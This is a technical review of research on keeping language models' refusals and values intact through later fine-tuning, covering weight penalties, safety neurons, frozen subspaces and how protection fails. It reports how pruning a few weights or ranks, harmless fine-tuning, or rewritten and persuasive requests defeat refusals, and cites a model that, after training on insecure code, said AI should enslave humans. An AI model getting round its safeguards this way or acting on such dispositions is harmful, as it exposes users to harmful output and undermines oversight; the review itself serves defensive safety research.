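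LoRA, which all three studies used, causes a further problem. It represents the change to a matrix of weights as a product, BA, in which B normally starts at zero. Suppose for simplicity that A and B are single numbers, a and b. The effect of a small change in a is proportional to b, so at the start both that effect and the Fisher information for a are zero. The penalty would then restrain b but leave a unrestrained. Once b had moved even slightly, the model could change the product by changing a without penalty. Measuring importance on newly added LoRA weights therefore leaves half the matrices unprotected. Measuring it after safety training on the same added weights would avoid this, as would penalising changes to the product itself.

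Even with these problems fixed, a weight penalty may not be enough. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that methods need to constrain the model's internal activity as well as its weights.

### More favourable results

Two other studies found that adding a penalty of this kind helped, though neither measured refusals. In *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce conflict between training a model to follow instructions and training it on human preferences. They alternated between portions of the two datasets and penalised changes to weights that were important for the other kind of training. In a test with LLaMA2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to reference answers 60.1% of the time with the penalty and 54.8% without it.

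The evidence is weaker than the gap suggests. The comparison used the same 200 validation instructions that were used to tune the penalty strength. With so few instructions, a five-point difference is only about one standard error, although two other measures of quality also favoured the penalty. Human raters gave a larger model slightly worse toxicity scores with the full method than with standard training (8.48 against 8.87, where higher seems to mean less toxic).

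It is also doubtful that this was a test of importance weighting. To save computation, Wang, Zhou and colleagues replaced the Fisher information with a measure of how far each block of weights had moved during earlier training. The importance of block i is

F_i = F_max · e^(C_i) / Σ e^(C_j),

where C_i is the average squared movement of the weights in the block, and the sum runs over all the blocks. Fine-tuning usually moves weights by far less than 0.01, so C_i is far below 0.0001 and e^(C_i) is almost exactly 1 for every block. Unless the researchers rescaled the movements, all the blocks had nearly the same importance, and the benefit came from something close to a uniform penalty.

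The study that comes closest to protecting a value with EWC is *Act on What You See* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used OmniVLA, a robot control model with seven billion weights that turns camera images and goals into movements. The researchers first trained it to keep further away from people than from objects, using pairs of images in which software had replaced a pedestrian with something like a litter bin or a traffic cone. The model gave the person more room in 53% of test pairs before this training, which is close to chance, and in 96% afterwards. They then trained it to slow down or stop before a collision and compared several ways of preserving what it had learned first. Each table row from the third onwards adds one measure to the row above.

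| Protection | Gives people more room | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None, standard LoRA | 41% | 326 |
| Separate pathway for social information | 74% | 1,593 |
| EWC measured on safe situations | 87% | 671 |
| Frozen middle-layer weights | 84% | 374 |
| EWC based on the person–object pairs | 93% | 334 |

Standard training on collisions erased the social behaviour completely. The largest gain came from changing the architecture to give the part of the model that chooses actions direct access to a middle layer where the difference between people and objects is clearest. EWC then added 13 percentage points in its first form and 9 in its second. It also reduced near-collisions, apparently because the new training did less damage to the robot's behaviour in situations that were already safe. Behaviour got worse in 25% of those situations without EWC, compared with 3.6% with full protection.

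Keeping away from people and avoiding collisions are compatible aims, so one setting of the weights can serve both. The last row also suggests that EWC works better when the importance estimates come from examples of the value itself. But the final model gave people only 4.5 centimetres more room than objects on average, and the comparison used recorded images, not a robot moving among pedestrians. The table has no row with a uniform penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from weighting the penalty by importance.

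### When narrow training changes broad values

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's dispositions far outside that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. This happened about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and never with the original model. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

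Later in 2025, David Kaczér and colleagues compared four defences that a company could apply while fine-tuning a customer's model. The first penalised changes in the model's output probabilities, the second penalised changes in its internal features, the third projected the weight changes onto directions associated with safety, and the fourth mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples. None scaled a penalty by the importance of individual weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether EWC would help.

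Emergent misalignment would be a hard test for EWC. If an engineer measured importance only on refusals, the penalty might not stop the model from becoming deceptive or hostile in conversations where nobody asks for anything harmful. The examples used to measure importance would also have to cover honesty, attitudes to people and much else. Even then, training on insecure code would still tend to change any weights that both honesty and the new task depended on. The experiment would also need to measure how well the model learned the new task, because a penalty that prevented learning would prevent misalignment too.

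## How would one find the weights that matter for values?

EWC, SI and MAS all measure how much a weight matters to a network's behaviour on particular examples. An engineer who wants to protect values must therefore first choose examples that represent them.

The proportions of the examples matter too, because a weight's importance is averaged over the dataset. Suppose a dataset contains 900 refusals of harmful requests and 100 cases in which the model admits a mistake. A weight that matters only for admitting mistakes will score a ninth as high as one that matters just as strongly only for refusing. The engineer could avoid this by computing importance separately for each value and giving each weight its highest score.

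### Choosing the examples

Most research has used refusals, which are easy to collect and score. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave Llama2-7B-chat 420 harmful requests and saved its refusals. They made two versions of this dataset, one with the full responses and one with only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". Importance scores measured on the short version reflect what makes the model start to refuse. Scores measured on the full version also count weights that help write the explanation that follows, which is mostly ordinary English.

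Moral judgements cover a wider range, but the wording of the prompts can distort the results. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied how models complete phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". In one small model they found 91 features (patterns that a second network extracts from the model's internal activity) that seemed to separate moral prompts from neutral ones. The average activity of these features was 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. Ending the neutral prompts with "morally" raised the average to 0.096, and ending the moral prompts with "typically" lowered it to 0.007, so the features were mostly detecting the word "morally". Importance scores measured on such prompts could likewise lead to protecting the weights that process this word rather than those that matter for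 values.

Preference comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers, partly correct for this. The loss depends on the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. Suppose increasing a weight that helps with grammar raises the log-probability of one answer at a rate of 3 and the other at 2.9. The squared gradient for that weight is 9 for the first answer alone, but only 0.01 for the difference. However, comparisons reflect whatever the judges preferred, which may include length or politeness as well as honesty.

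The most direct evidence of a value would come from examples in which acting on it means giving something up, as when an agent reports its own error although hiding it would earn a higher score. Such examples are harder to build, and the agent must already choose well in them. The Fisher information describes the model's current predictions, so if the agent hides its errors half the time, EWC will protect that habit. None of the studies discussed below measured weight importance on such examples.

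Questionnaires are a poor way to find the weights that matter for values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put survey questions to 106 models in about 31.8 million queries and converted the answers into scores on ten basic human values, which allow models to be compared with one another and with people. But Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* that multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions mainly reveal whether a model understands a value, not whether it leans towards it. A search based on such questions could therefore find the weights that matter for describing honesty, which may differ from those that make a model honest.

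### Subtracting what everything needs

Even with well-chosen examples, a general importance score also picks out weights that the model needs for everything it writes. A model can't refuse politely without grammar. Wei and colleagues dealt with this by comparing importance on two datasets, the refusals and a set of ordinary instructions from which they had removed anything related to safety. They scored each weight W_ij with a measure called SNIP:

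I_ij = the average of |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|,

where L is the loss on the saved response. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. In each row of each weight matrix, they took the top q% of weights by their score on refusals and discarded any that were also in the top p% by their score on ordinary instructions. They tried many values of p and q, and the best were around 5%. (They call the selected entries neurons, but each is a single weight.)

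They then pruned the selected weights by setting them to zero. They measured safety on 100 other harmful requests and general ability on six standard tests, on which the original model averaged 58%. Removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to nearly 100%, while average accuracy stayed above 50%. This loss of accuracy is larger than it sounds, because each test question has only two to four options and guessing would score about 38%. When an attacker could also add adversarial text to the request or manipulate how the model chose its words, removing less than 1% of the weights was enough, and accuracy stayed above 53%.

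The subtraction was essential because the weights with the highest scores on refusals included ones the model needed to write properly at all. When Wei and colleagues removed the highest-scoring weights without the subtraction, accuracy fell to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. The model also lost all its safety by their measure, but that measure counts any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even gibberish.

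Wei and colleagues also tried removing ranks, the simple parts that add up to a weight matrix. Each rank produces one pattern of output. They recorded each layer's outputs on the two datasets, found the dominant patterns in each, and removed from the safety patterns any overlap with the general ones. Each matrix had 4,096 ranks. Removing six safety ranks, after taking out their overlap with the top 96 general ones, raised the attack success rate to 71% under normal use and to over 90% under the two kinds of attack. Accuracy remained at 58%. This is the best evidence that part of what makes a model refuse is small and separate from its general ability.

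Wei and colleagues then tested whether freezing weights protects refusals. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the model on 10, 50 or 100 harmless instructions. The table gives the attack success rate afterwards.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
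| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably only when there were very few training examples. With two thirds of the weights frozen, training on 100 harmless examples still removed almost all of the model's refusals. Wei and colleagues suspect that the training created new pathways that bypassed the old safety mechanism.

The SNIP score may also have been the wrong one for choosing which weights to freeze. SNIP estimates the damage from deleting a weight, while EWC needs an estimate of the damage from changing it slightly. For example, if one weight is 0.01 with a gradient of 5 and another is 2 with a gradient of 0.1, SNIP scores them 0.05 and 0.2 and ranks the second higher. EWC uses their squared gradients, 25 and 0.01, so it would protect the first far more strongly. Both methods rely on the gradient of the loss, so both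 tend to underrate weights behind refusals that the model makes with great confidence.

### Measuring how much two tasks share

The original EWC paper has a way to measure how far two tasks rely on the same weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compute the Fisher information for each task and rescale each set of importances so that it adds up to 1. They then calculate a distance between the two rescaled matrices, F̂₁ and F̂₂:

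d² = ½ tr(F̂₁ + F̂₂ − 2(F̂₁F̂₂)^½),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 − d². With only the diagonal of each matrix, this simplifies to

overlap = Σ √(f₁,i · f₂,i),

where f₁,i and f₂,i are weight i's shares of the total importance for the two tasks. The overlap is 0 if the tasks use entirely different weights and 1 if they use the same weights in the same proportions. If one task has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 on two weights and the other has 0.1 and 0.9, the overlap is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so even a fairly high figure can hide a large difference.

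Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how much the important weights overlapped between their shuffled-digit tasks. An engineer could apply the same measure to values by comparing the weights that matter on value examples with those that matter on general text. For a reference point, the engineer could split the value examples into two groups that cover different situations and measure the overlap between them. If the two groups overlap with each other no more than with general text, the high-scoring weights are probably the ones for writing English.

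Wei and colleagues compared the 5% of weights ranked most important for refusals with the 5% ranked most important for ordinary instructions. They measured overlap as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was smaller in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, than in its attention layers, which carry information between tokens. This suggests the MLP layers are a better place to look for weights specific to refusals.

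A large overlap shows that two tasks depend on the same weights, but the tasks don't necessarily conflict, because they may need those weights to change in the same direction or not at all.

### Safety neurons

Some researchers search for neurons instead of single weights. A neuron in an MLP layer produces one number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal state in proportion to that number. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the neurons whose activations change most when a model learns to be safe. The researchers trained three instruction-following models on pairs of more and less harmful answers. This training only rescaled activations, so each neuron kept its meaning and the researchers could compare it before and after.

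The researchers had the version without safety training answer a set of prompts. They ran both versions on those answers and calculated each neuron's change score, which is the square root of the average squared difference between its activations in the two versions. To test whether the highest-scoring neurons affect behaviour, they used activation patching. For each token of an answer, they ran the safety-trained version, copied the chosen neurons' activations into the other version, and let that version produce the token.

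Copying 20,000 neurons, or 3–6% of the total, gave two of the models nearly all the safety that the training had added and gave the third about four fifths of it, as scored by another model. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The neurons had been found on one dataset but also worked on others, reproducing 71–82% of the gain on the two hardest collections of harmful requests. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the neurons they found overlapped by more than 95%.

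The neurons weren't specific to safety, though. Chen and colleagues repeated the search after training on other kinds of preference. The ranking of neurons for safety correlated strongly with the ranking for helpfulness, and much less with those for reasoning or extracting information. About 15,000 neurons were on both the safety and helpfulness lists. Copying the activations of these shared neurons from a helpfulness-trained Llama2 into the safety-trained one made it more helpful but less safe, and copying in the other direction did the reverse. Safety and helpfulness seem to use many of the same neurons in different ways. Later training on helpfulness would therefore change the neurons that safety depends on, and locating them more precisely wouldn't resolve the conflict.

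Protecting a neuron means protecting many weights. Each MLP neuron in Llama2-7B has 12,288 weights, so 20,000 neurons have about 246 million, or nearly 4% of the model. Even if these weights stayed fixed, changes in earlier layers could still alter when the neurons become active.

Other definitions give different numbers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, put safety neurons at less than 1% of the total. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), they count neurons that are active on harmful queries and dormant on harmless ones, which excludes neurons that serve both safety and helpfulness. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) instead scores each neuron by how far the pattern it adds points towards refusal. It also notes that MLP neurons can't compare tokens, so they can't detect which part of a request is harmful and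 can only process a signal that is already there. Protecting these neurons alone would leave the attention layers that supply the signal unprotected.

### Neurons for particular values

Su and colleagues looked for neurons tied to human values other than safety. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's four broad groups of values: openness to change, self-transcendence (concern for others), conservation (tradition and security) and self-enhancement. They wrote 640 descriptions of people who hold a value or its opposite, and about 15,000 questions about everyday situations, many with competing priorities. They then had the model read a description and answer a question from that person's point of view.

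The researchers compared how often each neuron was active under descriptions of the value and under descriptions of its opposite. They counted it as a value neuron if the two rates differed by more than 3 percentage points. To test these neurons, they amplified those that were more active for the value and suppressed those that were more active for its opposite. For example, if a neuron was active on 60% of the value's prompts and 50% of the opposite's, a difference of 10 percentage points, their usual setting multiplied its activation by 1.2. Another language model then rated how strongly the answers expressed the value. In most cases, editing these neurons had a larger effect than editing neurons found by three other methods, which had not been designed for values.

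It's doubtful that these neurons hold the model's own values, because the model was told which outlook to adopt and the neurons may only help it play that role. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared the values a model expresses when a prompt asks for them with those it expresses unprompted, and found that some neurons are involved in both cases and others in only one. An engineer who wants to protect a model's own values should therefore use examples that don't tell the model which values to express, or at least check that the same neurons matter without that instruction.

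### Directions and subspaces

A value may also depend on a combination of weights that each matter little alone. In the earlier example of a network whose answers depend only on the sum of two weights, each weight has an importance of 10. If an engineer describes the same network by the sum and difference of the weights, suitably rescaled, the sum has an importance of 20 and the difference has none. Freezing the sum then protects the old answers completely and leaves the difference free to change as the network learns.

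In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to refusals. They recorded each layer's inputs while the model processed harmful requests and refusals, and found the main directions in which those inputs varied. They rewrote the layer's weights in terms of these directions, measured how sensitive the loss on refusals was to each new coordinate, and froze the most sensitive 10% before training the model on a new task.

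In one test with a safety-trained Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate after further training was 54% with nothing frozen, 34% with 10% of the ordinary weights frozen, 18% with half of them frozen, and 15% with 10% of the rotated coordinates frozen. Rotation helped less on the chat version of the model. After training on school mathematics, the attack success rate was 20.8% with no protection, 9.2% with important ordinary weights frozen, and 6.9% with rotated coordinates frozen. Freezing ordinary weights also left the model slightly better at mathematics (40.4% against 39.0%). Most of the benefit there came from choosing weights by their importance for refusals, and rotation added a little more.

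Freezing worked much better here than in the experiments of Wei and colleagues. Kim, Won and colleagues selected weights by gradient size, which is closer to EWC's measure, and trained on mathematics instead of general instructions. Either difference could explain the better results.

They also tested two methods from Zhao and colleagues. The first is based on safety neurons. The second, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, separates safety neurons from the "foundation neurons" that the model needs for general abilities. Compared with unprotected training, the first method left all six models less safe, and the second left five of them less safe. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate was about 55% with either method and 9% without protection. Zhao and colleagues had found that retraining the safety neurons made models much safer. If the comparison included that retraining, it tested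 more than freezing, but the results still suggest that neurons chosen to make a model safe may not be the right ones to freeze.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) doubt that any set of directions in the space of weights is specific to safety. They would call a set of directions a "safety subspace" only if training that affects safety moved the weights mainly along those directions, and training on unrelated tasks hardly moved the weights along them. They tested five models with one to seven billion weights.

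To find directions in the weights that might matter for safety, researchers subtracted each model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards and took the largest components of the change. They then trained the safe models on mathematics or on harmful answers. Both kinds of training moved the weights along these candidate directions to about the same degree, and no more than along random directions. But movement along the candidate directions affected behaviour more than movement along random ones: it produced a larger improvement in mathematics after training on mathematics, and a larger increase in harm after training on harmful answers. The model seems to be most sensitive to these directions in general.

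In a second experiment, a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to remove the resulting harmfulness by deleting the part of the weight change along the candidate directions. This reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as deleting random directions, and it hurt performance on mathematics more.

They then compared the main directions of the different weight changes. Safety training and harmful training never had the largest overlap, though they should have if safety had its own subspace, since they move the same behaviour in opposite ways. For the models trained specifically on safety, the largest overlap was between safety training and mathematics. The result was similar for the model's internal activity, where some sets of harmful prompts overlapped more with mathematics prompts than with each other.

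These experiments are good evidence against filtering weight changes through their largest components, but they could miss a small safety-specific part. The overlap measure averages over all the main directions, so two sets of 100 directions that share 99 have an overlap of 0.99, even if the remaining one controls refusal. Such a part could realistically exist, since Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activity mediates refusal. Wei and colleagues also disabled most refusals by removing six ranks per matrix after subtracting the shared part.

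### Giving values their own part of the network

A designer can avoid some of this searching by building the network so that its values are in a known place, such as a separate critic or a list of rewards for predicted features. The designer can then measure the weights' importance from the critic's output, or inspect the list.

How clean the separation is depends on the network's design. If the critic shares its early layers with the part that chooses actions, protecting only the critic's last layer still lets that layer's inputs change. The separation is harder to make in language models, because a deployed model normally runs without the reward model that helped train it.

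### Sparse or entangled?

On one reading of this evidence, values depend on few enough weights or neurons that one could find them. Removing 3% of a model's weights can stop it from refusing, and copying the activations of about 5% of its neurons can make it safe. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for several languages. It identifies neurons that matter for harmful requests, excludes those that also matter for ordinary text, and switches off the ones that remain. In Qwen3-8B this raised the average attack success rate by about 26%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

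The other reading is that values are too entangled with general ability to isolate. The weights that score highest for safety are also needed for grammar, most of the top safety neurons also contribute to helpfulness, and safety training has its largest effects in directions that are equally useful for mathematics.

A refusal can depend on both specialised and shared weights because it involves several steps. Wei and colleagues give the example of a request for five steps to commit fraud. The model has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and compose a refusal. Many other tasks use the first two steps, while the last may depend on a few specialised weights. Those weights are an ideal target for an attacker, who needs to disrupt only one step, whereas a defender has to preserve all of them, including the ones shared with other tasks.

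An engineer should set the penalty from the full importance scores, without subtracting general importance, because the subtraction would remove protection from shared weights that the value needs. The subtraction is still useful for finding weights that need extra protection. Later training on mathematics will tend to preserve grammar because it also depends on grammar, but it does nothing to preserve the weights that only refusals use. Protecting shared weights does slow learning, since new tasks are most likely to need those same weights.

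### Testing an identification

Before relying on a set of weights thought to encode values, an engineer should check that changing those weights changes the behaviour tied to the values, that it has little effect on other behaviour, and that the effect also appears in new situations.

Being able to read a value from part of a network doesn't show that the part affects behaviour. Wei and colleagues tested individual attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) in Llama2-7B-chat. For more than half of them, the activity of a single head was enough to tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most informative heads damaged safety less, for the same loss of general ability, than removing the weights they had found by subtraction. For EWC, an engineer could test causation by changing the chosen weights slightly and comparing the effect with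 that of changing the same number of random weights in the same layers. The engineer could also let the model forget a value, restore only the chosen weights to their old settings, and see whether the behaviour returned.

Showing that part of a model is specific to a particular value requires well-matched comparisons. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports removing the direction linked to one moral concern, such as fairness, from a model's activity. This damaged text about that concern more than text about other concerns. The experiment did not include a comparison with random directions, and the paper describes the result as preliminary. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests similar directions by adding them to a model's activity and checking whether its behaviour shifts as expected.

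In the most careful comparison, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ morally, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers had already identified ten attention heads in each of 14 models that seemed to matter for moral answers, by copying each head's output from one version of a pair into the other.

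On the new pairs, these heads accounted for the same share of the effect in moral judgements as in other judgements of conduct or work (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). The models were using general mechanisms for evaluation. Comparing moral prompts with the original neutral ones would have missed this, because at least 86% of all heads in the models without instruction training had larger effects on the moral prompts. The models also represented which standard applied, but removing that information from eight of them weakened moral verdicts by only 2–11% in seven and did not clearly weaken them in the eighth.

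The same heads did well on the other two tests. Removing them eliminated 37–39% of the difference between the models' judgements of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour in 400 scenarios that the researchers had not written, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads. Such heads may still be candidates for protection despite their lack of specificity, since a model needs them for its moral judgements even if it also uses them to judge manners. But a penalty that protected them could also make it harder for the model to revise its views on prudence or evidence.

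Current methods have the most left to prove on transfer, meaning whether weights found using one kind of behaviour also matter for others. Safety neurons work on new collections of harmful requests, and evaluation heads work on new moral scenarios, but neither result extends beyond the kind of behaviour researchers used to find them. Refusal is an especially narrow measure of values. A model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, and a model that refuses reliably might still flatter its users or hide its mistakes. A stronger test would identify weights using refusals alone, disturb them, and measure whether the model still reports its own errors when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. If it did, protecting the weights behind refusals would do little to protect its honesty.

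## Does holding the weights still hold the values still?

A model may stop refusing harmful requests even if an engineer finds the weights that matter for refusal and keeps them close to their old settings. A refusal depends on everything the network computes from the request, including what it computes with the unprotected weights.

### Going around the protected weights

Suppose a network refuses a request when a score is positive. A protected weight adds 2 to the score of every harmful request. Later training on general instructions strengthens other weights that favour answering, and together they subtract 3. The score is now −1, so the network complies, although the protected weight still adds 2.

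Wei and colleagues suspected a bypass of this kind when freezing two thirds of a model's weights failed to preserve its refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained safety-aligned models on 100 harmless examples, which raised the attack success rate from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%. They then used a "logit lens", which converts a model's internal state after each layer into scores for the possible next tokens. In the late layers of the original models, tokens that begin a refusal overtook tokens that begin a compliant answer. After the harmless training, the refusal tokens' scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance tokens' scores rose earlier and further. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Even without any change to the weights, adding a fixed refusal-style prefix cut the attack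 success rate by 50%.

EWC is less exposed to this problem than freezing because it penalizes changes to every weight according to that weight's importance. Any weight whose change would lower the score on the requests used to measure importance gets some protection. But EWC underestimates the combined effect of small changes, as in the earlier example of summed weights, so it offers little resistance to a bypass spread over thousands of weights.

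### Changing what a protected weight receives

Suppose the network has two layers, and its input x is 1 for a harmful request. The first layer computes h = wx, the second computes the score s = vh, and the network refuses if s is positive. Safety training leaves w = 1 and v = 2, so s = 2. An engineer then freezes v and trains the network on something else, which moves w to −0.5. Now h = −0.5 and s = −1, so the network complies. Although v is unchanged, it multiplies the drop of 1.5 in h into a drop of 3 in s.

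In general, the score changes by

Δs = vΔh + hΔv + ΔvΔh,

and freezing v removes only the last two terms. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* uses a version of this equation to argue that constraining weights alone can't preserve safety. That is too broad, because for a given request h can change only if some earlier weight changes. If importance is the squared gradient of s, then w has an importance of v²x² = 4 and v has an importance of w²x² = 1. EWC applied to both layers would therefore hold w four times as stiffly as v. The danger lies in protecting only part of a network, such as a critic's last layer or a set of safety neurons.

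In image classifiers, the inputs to later layers seem to change surprisingly little. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained networks on five classes of photographs and then on five others. Representations of the old images hardly changed in the layers near the input but changed a great deal in those near the output. Resetting only the layers nearest the output to their old weights greatly improved accuracy on the old classes. This would not have worked if the inputs to those layers had changed too much for the old weights to use. Guo, Chen and colleagues copied internal activity between a model's earlier and later versions and likewise traced the switch from refusal to compliance mainly to the final layer. Both experiments used one round of new training, so early layers could still drift over many rounds.

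### An estimate that holds only nearby

EWC measures each weight's importance at the anchor. In the two-layer example, w has an importance of 4 because v is 2. If new training moves v to 6, the importance of w should rise to 36, but EWC still uses the stored value of 4.

Guo, Chen and colleagues measured a change of about this size. They calculated the Fisher information on refusals along the most sensitive direction in each block of weights. Safety training had lowered it about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, it fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer. The corresponding figure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. An EWC penalty calculated before this further training would not have reflected the new sensitivity.

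The rise may partly be a symptom of fragile refusals, though they treat it as the cause. They used the empirical Fisher information, which rises as a model loses confidence in its refusals. In the earlier yes-or-no classifier, it rises by a factor of 2,500 if confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.5. However, lower confidence alone would not explain why the rise occurred only in the late layers.

A more accurate penalty would include higher derivatives of the old loss. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* explains that nobody does this because the storage grows as dᵏ for an estimate of order k in a network with d weights. A third-order estimate for a million weights could need 10¹⁸ numbers.

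Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested how well different measures predict forgetting. They trained a small network to recognise pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities had moved from the original ones, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, even though they measured it only on digits. Changes in internal activity explained about half. The distance the weights had moved, weighted by Fisher information, explained 58%. EWC penalises this weighted distance, so its penalty is only loosely related to forgetting.

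Changes in outputs predict forgetting less reliably in language models. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's language-model experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

### Why a safe start may not stay safe

In a model with billions of weights, the gradient of an unrelated task should be almost perpendicular to the few directions that matter for safety. Fine-tuning on harmless data ought then to be harmless. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how it could do damage anyway. The gradient changes as the weights move, so after a short training time t,

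θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·∇g·g,

where g is the initial gradient and ∇g describes how it changes from place to place. The first term is movement in the initial direction, and the second is the bend in the path.

For example, let a be a weight that matters for safety and b one that does not, both starting at 0, and let the new loss be −b − ab. The slope with respect to a is −b, which is zero at the start, so training first moves only b. As b grows, that slope steepens and a moves too. Early in training, after time t, b is about t and a is about t²/2. The damage to safety grows with the square of a, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

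Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result under three conditions: safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, the initial gradient nearly avoids them, and the training path bends towards them. They call the resulting damage inevitable, but their proof assumes the bend, which they did not measure in a language model because the calculation requires too much computation.

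They also argue that existing defences fail because they consider only the initial direction. This criticism does not apply to EWC, which pulls *a* back as soon as it leaves its anchor. With a stiffness of 8 in the example, *a* would never exceed *b*/8, but it would still rise with *b*, so the penalty slows the erosion but does not stop it.

In their experiments, they fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information on safe answers. This is essentially the EWC penalty with the interactions between weights included. When they trained all the weights, the score was much higher for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful examples than for ordinary harmless data. However, training on 100 school mathematics problems still raised the harmfulness of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24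 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, not far below the 3.86 from bad medical advice. With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. A penalty of this kind might therefore resist training on bad advice but miss much of the damage from harmless data.

### Situations that no old example covered

In the two-layer network, let h = wx + uz, where z is 1 if the request is part of a story and u starts at 0. If the engineer measured importance only on plain requests, z was always 0, so the importance of u, v²z², is also 0. Training on fiction can then move u to −2 without penalty. A plain harmful request still scores 2, and the network refuses it. The same request inside a story scores 2 × (1 − 2) = −2, and the network complies. An engineer who tested only plain requests would probably think the protection had worked, and replaying plain requests would not have prevented the failure.

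The results of Kim, Won and colleagues fit this pattern. They used harmful prompts and refusals to choose which coordinates to freeze, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics. The protected model refused every plainly worded harmful request in their test, but it complied with 9.6% of requests that another model had rewritten to get past its refusals and 18.0% of requests that used persuasion techniques. Some of this weakness probably existed before the mathematics training, since such attacks also work on models that nobody has fine-tuned.

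### How EWC and replay store old learning

Ramasesh and colleagues found that EWC, SI and replay all stabilise the layers near the output, but produce different representations there. For each task, they identified the main directions in which a layer's activity varied, then measured how much the two tasks' directions overlapped. Without protection, new training moved the activity for old images into the directions used by new images. With replay, the two tasks came to occupy nearly perpendicular directions in the highest layers, whereas with EWC and SI the tasks continued to share features.

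A value that shares features with newer skills may be more likely to apply when the agent uses those skills. But further training that changes the shared features would also affect the value, with only the penalty to prevent it. Ramasesh and colleagues studied image classifiers and tested neither possibility.

A 2020 version of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* also describes weight orthogonalisation, which can allow arbitrarily large changes in the higher layers without forgetting. Keeping weights still is therefore not the only way to preserve what a network does.

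### The case for a weight penalty

For small movements away from the anchor, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the old examples is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where Δθ is the change in the weights. This is the EWC penalty before the diagonal approximation. Staying close to the anchor also gives a looser guarantee for all other inputs, which replay and distillation don't offer. A network's outputs change smoothly with its weights, so if every weight stays close enough to its anchor, the response to any given input stays close to the old one.

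EWC gives up part of this guarantee to let the network learn. Suppose training keeps ΣF_iΔ_i² below 0.01, where F_i is the importance of weight i and Δ_i is the distance it has moved. A weight with an importance of 10 can move by at most 0.03, but one with an importance of 0.0001 can move by 10. Adding 0.01 to every importance would limit the second weight's movement to about 1, but would make new learning somewhat harder.

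The safe region around a model's settings can also vary in size. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning leaves the shape of the loss on harmful content largely intact, and uses that shape to restore refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the restored model's attack success rate was near zero and rose more slowly than with other methods as the weights moved away from their settings. An engineer could try to widen the safe region before adding a penalty.

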